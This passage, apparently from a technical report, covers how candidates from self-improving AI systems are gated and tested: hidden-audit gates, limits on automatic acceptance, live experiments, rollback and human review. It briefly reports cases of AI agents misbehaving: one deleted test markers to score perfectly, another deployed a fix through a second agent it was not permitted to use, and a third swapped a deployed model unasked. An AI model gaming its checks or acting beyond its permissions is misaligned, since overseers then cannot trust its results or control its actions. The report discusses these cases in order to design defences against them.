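As a remedy, Guo and colleagues propose SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop), which lets the model write tests but does not use those tests to decide whether a candidate is accepted.

1. The model submits a new program and new tests. If they fail basic validity checks, SEAL rejects them.
2. The new tests run on the new program. SEAL logs the result but does not use it to decide.
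3. A hidden audit plays both the incumbent and the candidate on the same fixed set of games. These games differ from the ones used for the final measurement, and the model cannot see or change them.
4. If the incumbent's audit score is b and the candidate's is c, SEAL accepts the candidate when c ≥ b − δ. The allowance δ is either a fixed number of points or a fixed share of b, whichever is larger.
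5. If SEAL accepts, the new program and tests replace the old ones. If it rejects, both the old program and the old tests stay.
6. The model learns only whether SEAL accepted or rejected.

The system chooses the games, so the model cannot pick easy ones. The games and scores are hidden, so the model cannot write a program to suit them, and the one-word answer gives it no number to increase. REUSE's guarantee depends on a similar restriction. The fifth step keeps a bad program from becoming the starting point for the next round and discards the tests that came with it, which might share its mistakes.

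SEAL doesn't require a candidate to improve on the incumbent. With a 10% allowance, a candidate with an audit score of 11.5 could replace an incumbent that scored 12.7, and small losses like this can add up over many rounds.

### What the comparison shows

Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with five alternatives. One had no protection. Another let the model make its tests stricter but not weaker. A third required each candidate to beat a trivial program. A fourth used the model's own tests to accept or reject candidates, and restored the old program and tests after a rejection. The last was SEAL with the audit scores revealed to the model. The table gives the mean Breakout score over three runs, plus or minus half the difference between the best and worst runs.

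| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a trivial program | Own tests, with restoration | SEAL | SEAL, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
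| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

Stricter tests did not reliably help, because a model can add demanding tests for situations that rarely come up in the game. For four of the six models, the mean was lower with stricter tests than with no protection. The same was true of requiring candidates to beat a trivial program, which they can do even if they are much worse than the incumbent.

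Three runs provide little evidence about any single model. Doubao's best and worst runs under SEAL were 52 points apart. But SEAL's mean was higher than the unprotected mean for all six models, which would happen less than 2% of the time if SEAL made no difference.

It is less clear that the hidden audit caused the improvement. The runs in the table did not all test the same number of candidates, so Guo and colleagues also ran a pilot with four models and an equal number of candidates per run. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the model's own tests acted as the gate with restoration, and 15.4 with SEAL. About four-fifths of the gain came without any outside test. With GPT-5.5's own tests as the gate, the final score was 19.9 in the pilot but only 7.2 in the main comparison, so the result depends heavily on the setup. Guo and colleagues conclude that some outside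 signal is necessary, which is more than the pilot supports.

The case for keeping the audit scores secret is weaker still. Revealing them made no difference for DeepSeek and lowered the results of Gemini, MiniMax and Kimi by 2 to 3.4 points, well within the spread of the runs. Only GPT-5.5 and Doubao dropped a lot, and Doubao's results varied enormously anyway. For five of the six models, SEAL with revealed scores still beat no protection. But ten rounds may be too few for a model to learn much from the scores, and a proposer that works against the same audit for hundreds of rounds would have far more opportunity.

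In three other games, SEAL did better than no protection in 9 of 12 comparisons and tied in 2. SEAL can only keep what the model has found, so it did not help DeepSeek or MiniMax in Pong, where both still lost every point.

SEAL is also vulnerable to noise. In a longer Breakout run with DeepSeek, it accepted two early programs and then rejected all 19 that followed. The second accepted program raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the true score from 17.6 to 13.8. A team could reduce such errors by replacing the fixed allowance with one of the statistical tests from the previous section.

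### Tests that are meant to change

A fixed test can also hold a search back. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), the benchmark became harder as the agents improved, but every proof still had to pass a formal proof checker to count as valid. The best agent solved 45.1% of a fixed set of held-out problems, compared with 32.0% for the best agent from a run whose benchmark never changed. The comparison somewhat favours the changing benchmark, because the first figure is the best result from several agents tested on those problems and the second is the better of two.

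*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but only between stages, so every candidate within a stage faces the same evaluator. The shop could similarly have a language model draft new questions once a month. The staff would write the answers, and nobody would change the set until the following month. The shop would also need to run the current prompt on the new questions, since its old score would not be comparable with the new candidates' scores.

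### What the agent's own evidence can show

Guo and colleagues also consider how well a gate could do if it saw only what the agent sees. Let P₊ be the distribution of that evidence when a candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and P₋ the distribution when it is worse. If α is the chance of rejecting a candidate that is no worse, and β the chance of accepting one that is worse, then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

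TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. One such event is the gate accepting the candidate, which has probability 1 − α if the candidate is no worse and β if it is worse. The difference, 1 − α − β, therefore cannot exceed TV. Rearranging gives the inequality, which *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) also describes as standard.

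If the distance is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Suppose the agent's tests pass 95% of the candidates that are no worse and 75% of those that are worse, and the gate's only information is whether a candidate passed. If the gate accepts every candidate that passes, it wrongly rejects 5% of the first group and wrongly accepts 75% of the second. Rejecting some of the candidates that pass would increase the first error rate by at least as much as it reduced the second.

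More tests help only if they provide new evidence. If a test passes 60% of the candidates that are no worse and 40% of the others, the distance is again 0.2. A majority vote of 25 such tests, all independent, reduces both error rates from 40% to about 15%. But if all 25 rest on the same wrong assumption about the game, they pass and fail the same candidates, and the distance remains 0.2.

The inequality doesn't show how small the distance is in practice. The agent's evidence includes the program itself, so a careful reader might see a fault that the tests miss. An outside audit helps only if it gives different results for better and worse candidates.

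### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, argue that a gate must sometimes be wrong even if it can read a candidate's entire code. They show that no gate can satisfy all of these premises:

1. The incumbent is a program, and a candidate can be any program at all.
2. Whether a candidate is better depends on what it does when it runs, however long that takes. In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and otherwise scores 0.
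3. The gate is also a program, and it always stops with an answer.
4. The gate never accepts a candidate that is not an improvement.
5. The gate never rejects a candidate that is an improvement.

Suppose the incumbent outputs 0, and a candidate runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can contain its own code, so such a candidate can exist. The gate always stops, so the candidate always outputs something. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement, which violates the fourth premise. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement, which violates the fifth.

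Requiring the gate to find just one improvement among many proposals doesn't help. The proposer can list this self-defeating program first and fill the rest of the list with copies of the incumbent. If the gate picks the first program, that program outputs 0, and if the gate picks anything else or nothing, it misses the only improvement.

Randomising the gate's decisions doesn't help either. If a randomised gate were right at least two-thirds of the time on every possible pair, another program could try all the gate's possible coin tosses, take the more likely answer and be right every time. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists.

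Moser and colleagues say that the mathematical tools are classical and that, for single candidates, the result is close to Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide nontrivial questions about what arbitrary programs do. The theorem does not cover gates that consult a person, which leaves open whether people can do better but is not evidence that they do.

A gate can satisfy one of the last two premises if it gives up the other. The Gödel machine requires a proof before it accepts a change, so it accepts only improvements if its proof system is sound. But Schmidhuber acknowledges in *Goedel Machines* that it will ignore a useful change if it cannot prove the change's value.

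### What the theorem rules out in practice

The statistical gates don't contradict the theorem, because they guarantee much less. PACE scores a candidate by its average on a stated set of tasks, where each attempt has to end, so it drops the second premise. It can accept a useless candidate up to 5% of the time, which breaks the fourth premise, and it often misses small improvements, which breaks the fifth. REUSE and TRUST also limit only certain errors on a given distribution of tasks, and they can miss improvements.

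A time limit also stops the self-defeating program from working. Moser and colleagues describe a gate that runs each of a fixed number of candidates for a fixed number of steps. If "improvement" means a higher score within that limit, the gate can find an improvement whenever the list contains one and never pick anything else. To contradict the gate, a candidate would first have to run the whole gate, including its tests of every candidate, and would run out of time.

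The theorem therefore rules out a fully automatic gate that is guaranteed to be right about every possible program when programs can run for any length of time. It does not determine how often a particular gate misjudges the candidates it receives. Every gate misjudges some candidate, but a second gate with more time may judge that candidate correctly.

The experiments failed for simpler reasons. Agent 114 could delete the markers instead of simulating its gate, and GPT-5.5 had written the tests that its Pong program passed. A team can deal with both problems by keeping the tests, and whatever they rely on, outside the code that the proposer can edit.

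A time limit can cause a gate to promote worse programs, even when the proposer has no influence over the test. In another example from Moser and colleagues, a program solves all 20 tasks in a benchmark but takes slightly too long on each, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough to pass one task but unable to solve another. After ten updates, its score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

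## From offline scores to live experiments

Even a test that the proposer cannot change may measure only a proxy for what the team wants. To learn how customers react to a new prompt, the support shop has to use it with real customers, which takes longer than running its 200 old questions and can do harm. Teams therefore often promote a candidate in stages, starting with quick offline tests and moving on to real users.

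### The stages of a promotion

An offline score comes from stored data, such as the shop's questions. Scoring takes so few resources that a team can reject hundreds of weak candidates before any user sees them. It detects only the kinds of mistake that the test covers, and only on past requests.

In a silent run, the system sends a copy of each real request to the candidate, logs its reply and shows the user only the incumbent's. This reveals crashes on odd inputs, slow replies, high costs and requests on which the two versions disagree. The team has to block the candidate's actions, or a user might get two refunds. A silent run also becomes less realistic as a conversation goes on, because the user's later messages respond to the incumbent's replies. It doesn't show whether users would have liked the candidate's replies.

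Next, the candidate serves a small share of traffic, which limits the damage if it fails. Suppose 10,000 customers contact the shop each week and 500 of them get the new prompt. A fault that affects one conversation in ten will show up on the first day, but a fault that affects one in a thousand has only a 39% chance of occurring that week. If one customer in 200 is Norwegian, the trial includes two or three Norwegians, and perhaps none of them asks about the return deadline, so version 15 could easily pass. Small changes in averages are also hard to detect. If 20% of customers normally write in again about the same problem, the trial could reliably detect a fall to about 15%, but not to 18%.

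A full live experiment assigns many more users at random to the candidate or the incumbent. Holidays and news then affect both groups alike, so the team can measure small average differences. The experiment can still miss harm to a small subset of users, or a change that users tire of after three months. The two groups can also influence each other. If a new video recommender makes a clip popular, the old one may start recommending it too.

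After launch, the candidate's slow effects can appear, but the team has no control group to measure them against unless it keeps some users on the old version. Rollback cannot undo harm already done. A recommender that trains on its own logs may also not return to its earlier behaviour after rollback, because the logs now include what users watched under the failed version.

### YouTube's fast agent

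*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* describes how YouTube divides the early and late stages between two agents, both running on Google's Gemini models. A fast agent nominates candidates, and a slow agent chooses which of them to test on users. The fast agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score finished ones. Training takes hours, but the user behaviour that YouTube cares about takes days or weeks to measure, so the fast agent uses proxy metrics.

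It takes on three roles, each with its own prompt and tools. One edits the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, and another edits the architecture. The third edits the reward, the formula that turns a user's behaviour into the number the ranking model learns to predict. A typical proposal changes about ten lines in a file of about a thousand. When a single role had to cover the whole codebase, the model began to make things up at around 400,000 tokens.

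The agent writes only the change because it tended to omit necessary settings when writing the whole file. Short changes also leave room in the prompt for about a hundred past results. By default, the agent proposed changes that were too small, such as a learning rate of 0.11 right after 0.1, so the engineers told it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation.

The engineers also tested what the agent needed in order to find good optimizers. Each setup had six runs of 70 ideas, and the losses were converted to a common scale on which lower is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.84 with the full history of past results, −0.72 with only the five best, and 1.05 with none. A smaller Gemini model with the full history averaged 0.85. The engineers also consider it critical to tell the model that it is an expert, but the evidence is weak. Without that instruction the average was −0.52, and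 the two intervals overlap almost completely.

### Why training loss cannot compare two rewards

For changes to the optimizer or the architecture, the fast agent compares the models' losses on validation data. This is fair because both models predict the same reward. A new reward changes what the model predicts, so the losses are no longer comparable. The YouTube engineers give the example of a model that predicts only clicks. It will have a lower loss than one that predicts both clicks and satisfaction because its task is easier, but the difference in loss doesn't show which model recommends better videos.

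Suppose the loss is the average squared difference between the prediction f and the reward r:

L = average of (f − r)²

If a candidate halves every reward, the model can halve every prediction, which cuts the loss to a quarter without changing the order of the videos. A candidate that gives every video a reward of 1 allows a loss of zero, because the model can always predict 1. Those predictions don't rank any video above another, but a greedy gate that compared losses would still promote the candidate.

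The reward role therefore uses a different measure. It first searches user logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also get more watch time. It then writes a new reward, trains a model on it and measures how well the model's predictions correlate with an outcome, such as whether the user watched for longer than a certain time. The outcome is the same for every reward, so the scores are comparable.

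Offline scores are proxies. A reward that favours long, mildly absorbing videos could score well on long watches without making users any happier. The logs also contain little evidence about videos that earlier models rarely recommended.

For one reward change, the system tuned four numbers through live experiments, without any offline metric. In two weeks it found settings that improved both the site-wide metric and the metric for the affected part of the site. Engineers had tried for several months without improving both.

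### How well proxies predict live results

The value of a proxy depends on how closely offline gains track live ones. If the two are roughly linearly related with correlation ρ, a candidate z standard deviations above average offline should be about ρz standard deviations above average live. With ρ = 0.3, a candidate two standard deviations above average offline is expected to be only 0.6 standard deviations above average live.

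To estimate ρ, a team needs candidates that it tested both offline and on users. YouTube's shared journal records both kinds of result, though the engineers do not publish the correlation. At the Chinese games company NetEase, an agent system completed 1,586 offline evaluations, but its archive does not fully link the candidates it evaluated to the versions that engineers later tested on users. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) therefore analyses the offline and live results separately. Even with complete records, a team that tests only its offline winners on users learns little about how the rejected candidates would have performed. To find out, it could occasionally give some traffic to a candidate with a middling offline score.

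*AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that combined ideas from research papers into new ranking models. Of 180 completed runs, 104 beat the baseline on public data. Kuaishou tested 22 on users, of which five had positive results and two qualified for launch. The baseline was a simplified version of Kuaishou's production model, so it was easier to beat. Even so, most of the 22 did not have positive results with users, which is a reason not to promote candidates on the offline score alone.

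A later report on the same project, *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), describes a sensible refinement, which is to compare each offline gain with the variation between repeated runs when choosing candidates for live tests.

### YouTube's slow agent

Once a day, YouTube's slow agent ranks all the candidates by their predicted performance with users, taking into account offline scores and any live results so far. It trains candidates that have newly entered the top K, where K is set by operators, and gives them traffic. Experiments already in the top K continue. If a candidate drops out of the top K, the agent ends its experiment and frees the machines.

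The ranking therefore determines when a test starts and stops. This saves traffic, but a test can end because a more promising candidate appeared or because results from the first few days were poor. The *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* paper gives no minimum duration or statistical rule for stopping. Since early results can influence when a test ends, ordinary 95% confidence intervals may be too narrow.

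The published prompt for the slow agent also includes a guardrail, an instruction to "maintain system safety" by keeping one metric's change at or below +1%. The language model might still misread a number or give a high rank to a candidate that exceeds the limit, and the published figure shows no check that would prevent this. YouTube may enforce the limit elsewhere, but the prompt alone relies on the agent that picks the candidates to comply. A few lines of code could compare the measured change with the limit and remove any candidate that exceeds it.

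Engineers give the fast agent a research idea at the start, and at the end they review the metrics that the slow agent has collected. The paper does not describe a silent run or conditions for rollback.

### What YouTube's launches gained

The table shows the published launches, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Surface" means the part of YouTube where the model ranks videos. The last two launches were on a different surface from the first seven.

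| Change | Site-wide metric | Surface metric |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer (RMSprop) | +0.06% [+0.03, +0.09] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| Training 4 times faster | −0.01% [−0.05, +0.03] | +0.06% [−0.02, +0.13] |
| Training 2 times faster again | +0.01% [−0.03, +0.05] | +0.09% [+0.04, +0.15] |
| Gated architecture | +0.06% [+0.02, +0.11] | +0.14% [+0.08, +0.21] |
| Refined activations in that architecture | −0.02% [−0.05, +0.01] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
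| New reward formula | +0.05% [+0.02, +0.08] | +0.17% [+0.13, +0.22] |
| Tuned reward settings | +0.05% [+0.01, +0.08] | +0.21% [+0.13, +0.29] |
| New optimizer (FTRL), second surface | +0.03% [+0.01, +0.05] | +0.16% [+0.06, +0.26] |
| Wide & Deep architecture, second surface | +0.08% [+0.04, +0.13] | +1.10% [+0.98, +1.22] |

Three of the nine site-wide results are not statistically significant. Two come from changes that made training cheaper, which is a good reason to launch if users are no worse off. But the confidence interval for the first includes a site-wide loss of up to 0.05%, as large as the gain from the new reward formula. In the third case, the refined activations clearly improved the surface metric but produced no detectable site-wide gain. People may have watched more on that surface and less elsewhere on YouTube, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

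For comparison, the engineers looked at every launch on their surface over the past six months. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches on the site-wide metric and 73% on the surface metric. The comparison includes only successful work by agents and humans, and leaves out how often each failed.

The number of failures could be large. The system runs about 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 by hand, and the paper reports that each requires no engineering time, down from one to ten hours. At 100 a week, six months would produce about 2,600 experiments, while the tables list nine launches. The paper does not report how many experiments reached users, or how many of those did harm. The published gains are also probably somewhat too high, because the team picked them from many noisy results.

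The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. Training each candidate costs as much as it did when engineers proposed the candidates, so training a hundred times as many costs about a hundred times as much.

### How many users a live test needs

Live tests also use up traffic. For a test with two equal groups, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of users in each group has to be about

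n = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the metric's standard deviation between users and δ is the difference to detect. The factor 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Suppose the metric's standard deviation equals its mean, which is plausible for something like watch time, where a few people watch a great deal. Detecting a gain of 0.06% would then take roughly 44 million users in each group, because σ/δ is 1/0.0006. Detecting a gain of 0.6% would take roughly 440,000 per group, because an effect ten times larger requires a hundredth as many users.

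Running 100 tests at once to detect gains of 0.06%, with one shared control group, would need about 4.4 billion users. The same person can take part in several experiments if the experiments change separate parts of a product, but two models cannot both rank the same page for the same visit. A system that proposes 100 changes a week to one model therefore has to reject most of them based on proxy metrics.

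In a three-week deployment at Kuaishou, the validation step rejected 268 of the agents' 374 ideas. For 64.7% of the rejected ideas, the setting they would have changed was already unavailable, for example because another live experiment was using it. Lao and colleagues suggest checking for such conflicts before the agents start generating ideas.

Historical data can reduce the number of users an experiment needs. Kuaishou's system uses a method called CUPED, which subtracts the part of each user's result that their behaviour before the experiment predicts. If the correlation between the earlier and later behaviour is ρ, the variance shrinks to 1 − ρ² of its original size. With ρ = 0.7, the variance roughly halves, and the required number of users falls from 44 million to about 22 million.

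Short tests on limited traffic can detect only large effects. In *A/B Agent* (2026), each round used 10% of production traffic, with a control group of the same size. After two days, one agent-written strategy showed a gain of 2.9% on one metric, with an interval from 0.4% to 5.4%. This is decent evidence that the strategy helped, but a test with an interval that wide would be too imprecise to detect the effects of most changes YouTube launched.

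### Estimating a route or policy from logs

Existing logs can sometimes replace part of a live test. Replaying old messages through the larger model shows whether its answers are right, but not whether those customers would have written in again. However, if the old router sometimes sent similar messages to the larger model at random, the logs already record how some customers reacted to its answers.

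Let μ(a|x) be the probability that the old router chose model a for request x, and π(a|x) the probability that the new one would. If r is the outcome and there are n log entries, the importance-weighted estimate of the new router's average outcome is

V = (1/n) × sum of [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × r

Suppose the old router sent hard queries to the large model 20% of the time, and the new one would always send them there. Each hard query in the log that went to the large model gets a weight of 1/0.2, so it counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar queries that went to the small model. Those other queries get a weight of zero.

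Suppose 200 of 1,000 hard queries went to the large model, and 150 of those customers had no further problem. The estimate for the new router is 5 × 150 / 1,000, or 75%. Its standard error is about 5.6 points, compared with 1.4 if the new router had served all 1,000 queries. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of queries reduces the error to about 3.1 points.

If the old router never sent hard queries to the large model, the logs contain no data on how that model handles them, and the formula divides by zero. The shop would first have to send a few of them there at random and record the probability each time. The selection has to be random because if staff had picked out the angriest customers for the large model, counting each one five times would produce an estimate for angry customers rather than for customers in general.

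The method also works poorly when a policy makes many decisions. If the old policy had a 20% chance of making each of the five choices that the new one would make, a matching log entry counts 3,125 times, and a handful of entries determine the estimate. Rankings are even harder to evaluate because ten videos have about 3.6 million possible orders, and the log will seldom contain the one that a new model would choose.

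### Who starts and stops a live experiment

Companies differ in how much of the live stage they leave to agents. At NetEase, automation ends when the system has packaged a promising candidate. Engineers choose which packages to test on users, and people decide in a launch review whether a candidate gets full traffic.

Kuaishou's AgentX sounds more independent because its report describes an agent that manages the rollout, but the prompts in the appendix require human involvement at two points. A person has to create the live experiment before the agent can fill in its settings, and the agent may not start the gradual rollout without explicit authorisation. If monitoring detects instability, the rollout halts. Once there is enough data, the agent decides whether to keep the change, discard it or extend the test. It may use live metrics to check that the system is healthy, but must judge significance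 from daily figures.

Kuaishou's AgentX combines several business goals into one score, so a loss on one measure does not automatically block a candidate, and a large enough gain can send it to an exception review. NetEase's offline gate rejects any candidate that pushes a protected metric past its limit, whatever else it improves. AgentX rejects fewer good candidates because of noise, but it also allows a gain in watch time to offset harm to something else.

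In the three-week deployment, AgentX ran 100 live experiments, and 10 of them qualified for launch. The company credits eight of those, on its main feed, with a combined 0.561% increase in time spent in the app. Only 2.7% of the agents' ideas qualified, compared with 5.1% of an engineer's, but the agents tested many more.

Meta's CORAL goes furthest in letting the agent act alone. In *CORAL*, Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain that a language model proposes new settings every three days, and the system applies them directly to a live recommender. In one deployment, the settings determine how many candidate videos each source may supply. People supervise the system but do not approve each change beforehand. The live experiment measures a change's effect only after it has reached users, and the result goes into the prompt for later rounds.

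Meta reduces this risk by giving each setting a fixed range and using ordinary code to adjust any proposal that would exceed the cost budget. Unlike the guardrail in YouTube's prompt, this budget limit holds even if the language model ignores it. However, it covers only cost, so a proposal within budget can still lead to worse video recommendations.

In the first round, watch time rose slightly, but viewing sessions did not change significantly. The agent then moved the budget more aggressively and lost that gain. After several more cycles, a test on millions of users showed 0.16% more sessions and 0.15% more watch time. On another Meta service, the agent cut serving costs by millions of dollars a year and then increased the savings by 44%. Meta reports that engagement was "statistically unchanged" but gives no interval, so readers cannot tell how large a loss the test could have missed.

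Google's AgenticRecTune also tunes settings, for the Discover feed. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in the introduction to *AgenticRecTune* that the workflow no longer needs human effort. An agent writes the code, divides the traffic and schedules the live test, but a user still has to review it before it starts. The test then runs for a set period, and the paper mentions no rule for ending it early.

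AgenticRecTune has no offline score. A second language model acts as a critic, filtering out weak proposals before the live test. One engagement metric rose by 0.75% with the critic and 0.29% without it. The paper describes its main gains as statistically significant but reports no confidence intervals, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the critic.

| System | Who starts the live test | What ends it | Who decides on full launch |
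|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The slow agent | The candidate drops out of the top K | Engineers review the metrics |
| AgentX | A person creates and authorises it, and an agent configures it | Instability, or a verdict after enough data | Launch review |
| CORAL | The agent, every three days | The next configuration replaces it | No separate decision described |
| AgenticRecTune | An agent, after a user's review | The end of a set period | Not stated |

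### Rollback triggers

None of the four papers gives a numerical condition for restoring an earlier version after launch. AgentX comes closest by halting the rollout for instability. CORAL's agent can reverse a harmful change in the next cycle, but by then users may have been exposed to it for three days.

A rollback trigger should name the metric, the limit, the period over which to measure it, and who or what acts. The shop might restore version 14 automatically if more than 2% of replies in a ten-minute period fail to arrive. It might alert the head of support if the share of customers asking for a person rises by half over a day. A single leak of one customer's details to another should trigger an immediate return to the old prompt.

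Frequent checks cause false alarms. Suppose a script compares the new prompt with the old one every hour for a week, using separate data each time, and restores the old prompt whenever the new one looks worse at the 5% level. Over 168 checks, a harmless prompt would trigger about eight false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm that week to about 5%, the script would have to require a difference of about 3.4 standard errors at each check, and it would then miss moderate harm.

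The team does not need to be that strict about rollbacks, because an unnecessary one takes an afternoon and perhaps delays an improvement. It can therefore accept more false alarms than false promotions. It can also respond in tiers, as AgentX's guardrails do, blocking severe damage automatically and sending moderate changes to a person.

The trigger also needs something to compare against. If every customer has version 15, a rise in complaints on Monday may only mean that people had time to open their parcels at the weekend. CORAL's agent has the same problem when it has no experiment and compares the periods before and after a change. With three-day cycles, it may be comparing a Friday-to-Sunday period with a Monday-to-Wednesday one. The shop could keep 5% of its customers on version 14 for a month as a comparison. This would also confirm that version 14 still works in case of an emergency,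 since an old prompt may call an order-lookup tool that the engineers have since removed.

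## What review a machine-generated candidate needs

The shop's head of support read version 15 of the prompt line by line before it went to every customer. She can do that for one prompt a month. If the proposer and the gate produce a winning prompt every day, she will have to decide which ones can go live without her reading them.

### The case for skipping individual review

A team can let a gate promote candidates that nobody has read if four premises hold:

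1. The gate measures everything that matters about a candidate.
2. The test is sound, so a better score means a better candidate.
3. The gate's error rate is tolerable at the volume of candidates it handles.
4. The team can undo the damage from a bad promotion.

If all four premises are true, a reviewer can find only faults that are rare enough to accept and easy enough to repair, and her time is better spent elsewhere. The reasoning is valid, so the conclusion depends on whether the premises are true.

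No gate measures everything that matters about a prompt that talks to customers. The shop's gate counts right answers and improper refunds. If a new prompt made the assistant ask for a date of birth before it looked up an order, neither count would change. A gate can more plausibly measure everything that matters about a small technical setting. Raising the time limit on order lookups from three seconds to four can make replies slower and failed lookups rarer, and the shop can measure both.

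The size of a change is a poor guide to how much review it needs. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. An AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer later said they would have missed it.

The soundness of the test is easier to establish because it doesn't depend on the individual candidate. A team can check a test once and rely on it for hundreds of candidates, as long as no candidate can alter the questions, the marking or the logs used for marking. Agent 114's test didn't meet this condition, and the agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers the test looked for.

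Volume can turn a tolerable error rate into an intolerable one. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. If one change in a thousand were harmful and got past every check, two or three harmful changes a day would have got through in May and more than 30 a day in September.

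Whether a person should read a particular candidate also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that a candidate is harmful although it passed the gate, d the chance that a reviewer would notice, L the loss she would prevent by refusing it, and c the cost of her time. Reading it is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

Suppose half an hour of reading costs £30, the chance that a candidate is harmful (p) is 0.5%, and the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful one (d) is 30%. The review then pays for itself only if a harmful candidate would cost more than £20,000. A clumsy greeting would cost far less, but a leak of customers' records could easily cost more. If the reviewer is tired and d falls to 5%, the threshold rises to £120,000.

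The loss L includes the harm done before someone notices the fault and any harm a rollback cannot repair, so a quick rollback helps only if the team also notices the fault quickly. The shop's engineer restored version 14 in an afternoon, but by then Norwegian customers had been getting the wrong return deadline for a month.

### What the reviewer should check

The gate has already scored the candidate, so a reviewer who goes through the same 200 questions again adds little. She should start with behaviour that the gate doesn't measure. Reading the new prompt helps but can miss problems, since a few harmless-looking sentences about honey and dolphins were enough to ruin a model's performance in mathematics. She can learn more from conversations in which the old and new versions behave differently. A script can pick the thirty with the largest differences, and she can add requests that the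 evaluation set lacks, such as a return from Norway.

The reviewer also has to find out whether the candidate can do or see anything that the incumbent could not. In a guide for engineering teams, Anthropic gives the example of a new panel that shows insurance customers the status of their claims. The panel could pass any test of whether it shows the right status, but when a request fails, its code logs the claims system's entire response, including the policyholder's name.

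An agent can also have wider access than its permissions show, because it may be able to ask other agents to act for it. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, describes an agent that investigates faults. It could read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it could not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. Nobody had told it to do this, and a human review step caught it. Clinton concludes that an agent's boundaries must account for the other agents it can reach. The case also suggests that a team should review an agent's permissions whenever it replaces the underlying model, even if the permissions haven't changed.

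Reach means how many requests, users and other systems the candidate affects. A sentence about gift cards affects a few conversations a day, while one about tone affects every reply. An edit to an agent that writes later candidates reaches even further, because those candidates inherit it.

A reviewer can judge reversibility by assuming the candidate is bad and asking who would notice, how soon, and what would remain wrong after a rollback. For example, if the candidate can issue refunds on its own, a rollback stops further refunds but doesn't recover the money already paid out.

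Finally, the change has to match its stated reason. In Anthropic's insurance example, the written plan said that the panel must store claim data for reuse, because the older system behind it accepts only 50 requests a second. The code instead requested the data again every time the panel was redrawn. A reviewer who saw only the code would have had no reason to object. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports a larger mismatch. In a September 2026 test, an agent asked to fix an application's wrong answers replaced the deployed model without being told to.

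If a proposer describes its edit as "clarify the return deadline" but the edit also changes when the assistant hands over to a person, the head of support should send it back and ask for two candidates, so that each change has its own reason and test.

### Claude Ship

Software teams have gone furthest in automating these checks. Programmers propose a change to shared code as a pull request, and colleagues review it before someone merges it into the main version. The AI reviewer that Anthropic released in March 2026 did not approve pull requests, and Anthropic called approval "still a human call". On 23 November, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which can approve them. With the right policy and GitHub's automatic merging switched on, a change can be proposed and merged without human involvement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code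 changes* (2026).

Claude Ship separates three jobs:

- Code Review looks for faults. Several agents examine the change from different angles, and others try to refute what they find.
- PR Steward repairs the change when a test fails, when it conflicts with someone else's work or when a reviewer objects. After each repair it posts a comment on what it changed and how to undo it. It cannot approve or merge anything.
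- Claude Approvals applies the team's approval policy, a file in plain language that states which changes Claude may approve and which need a person.

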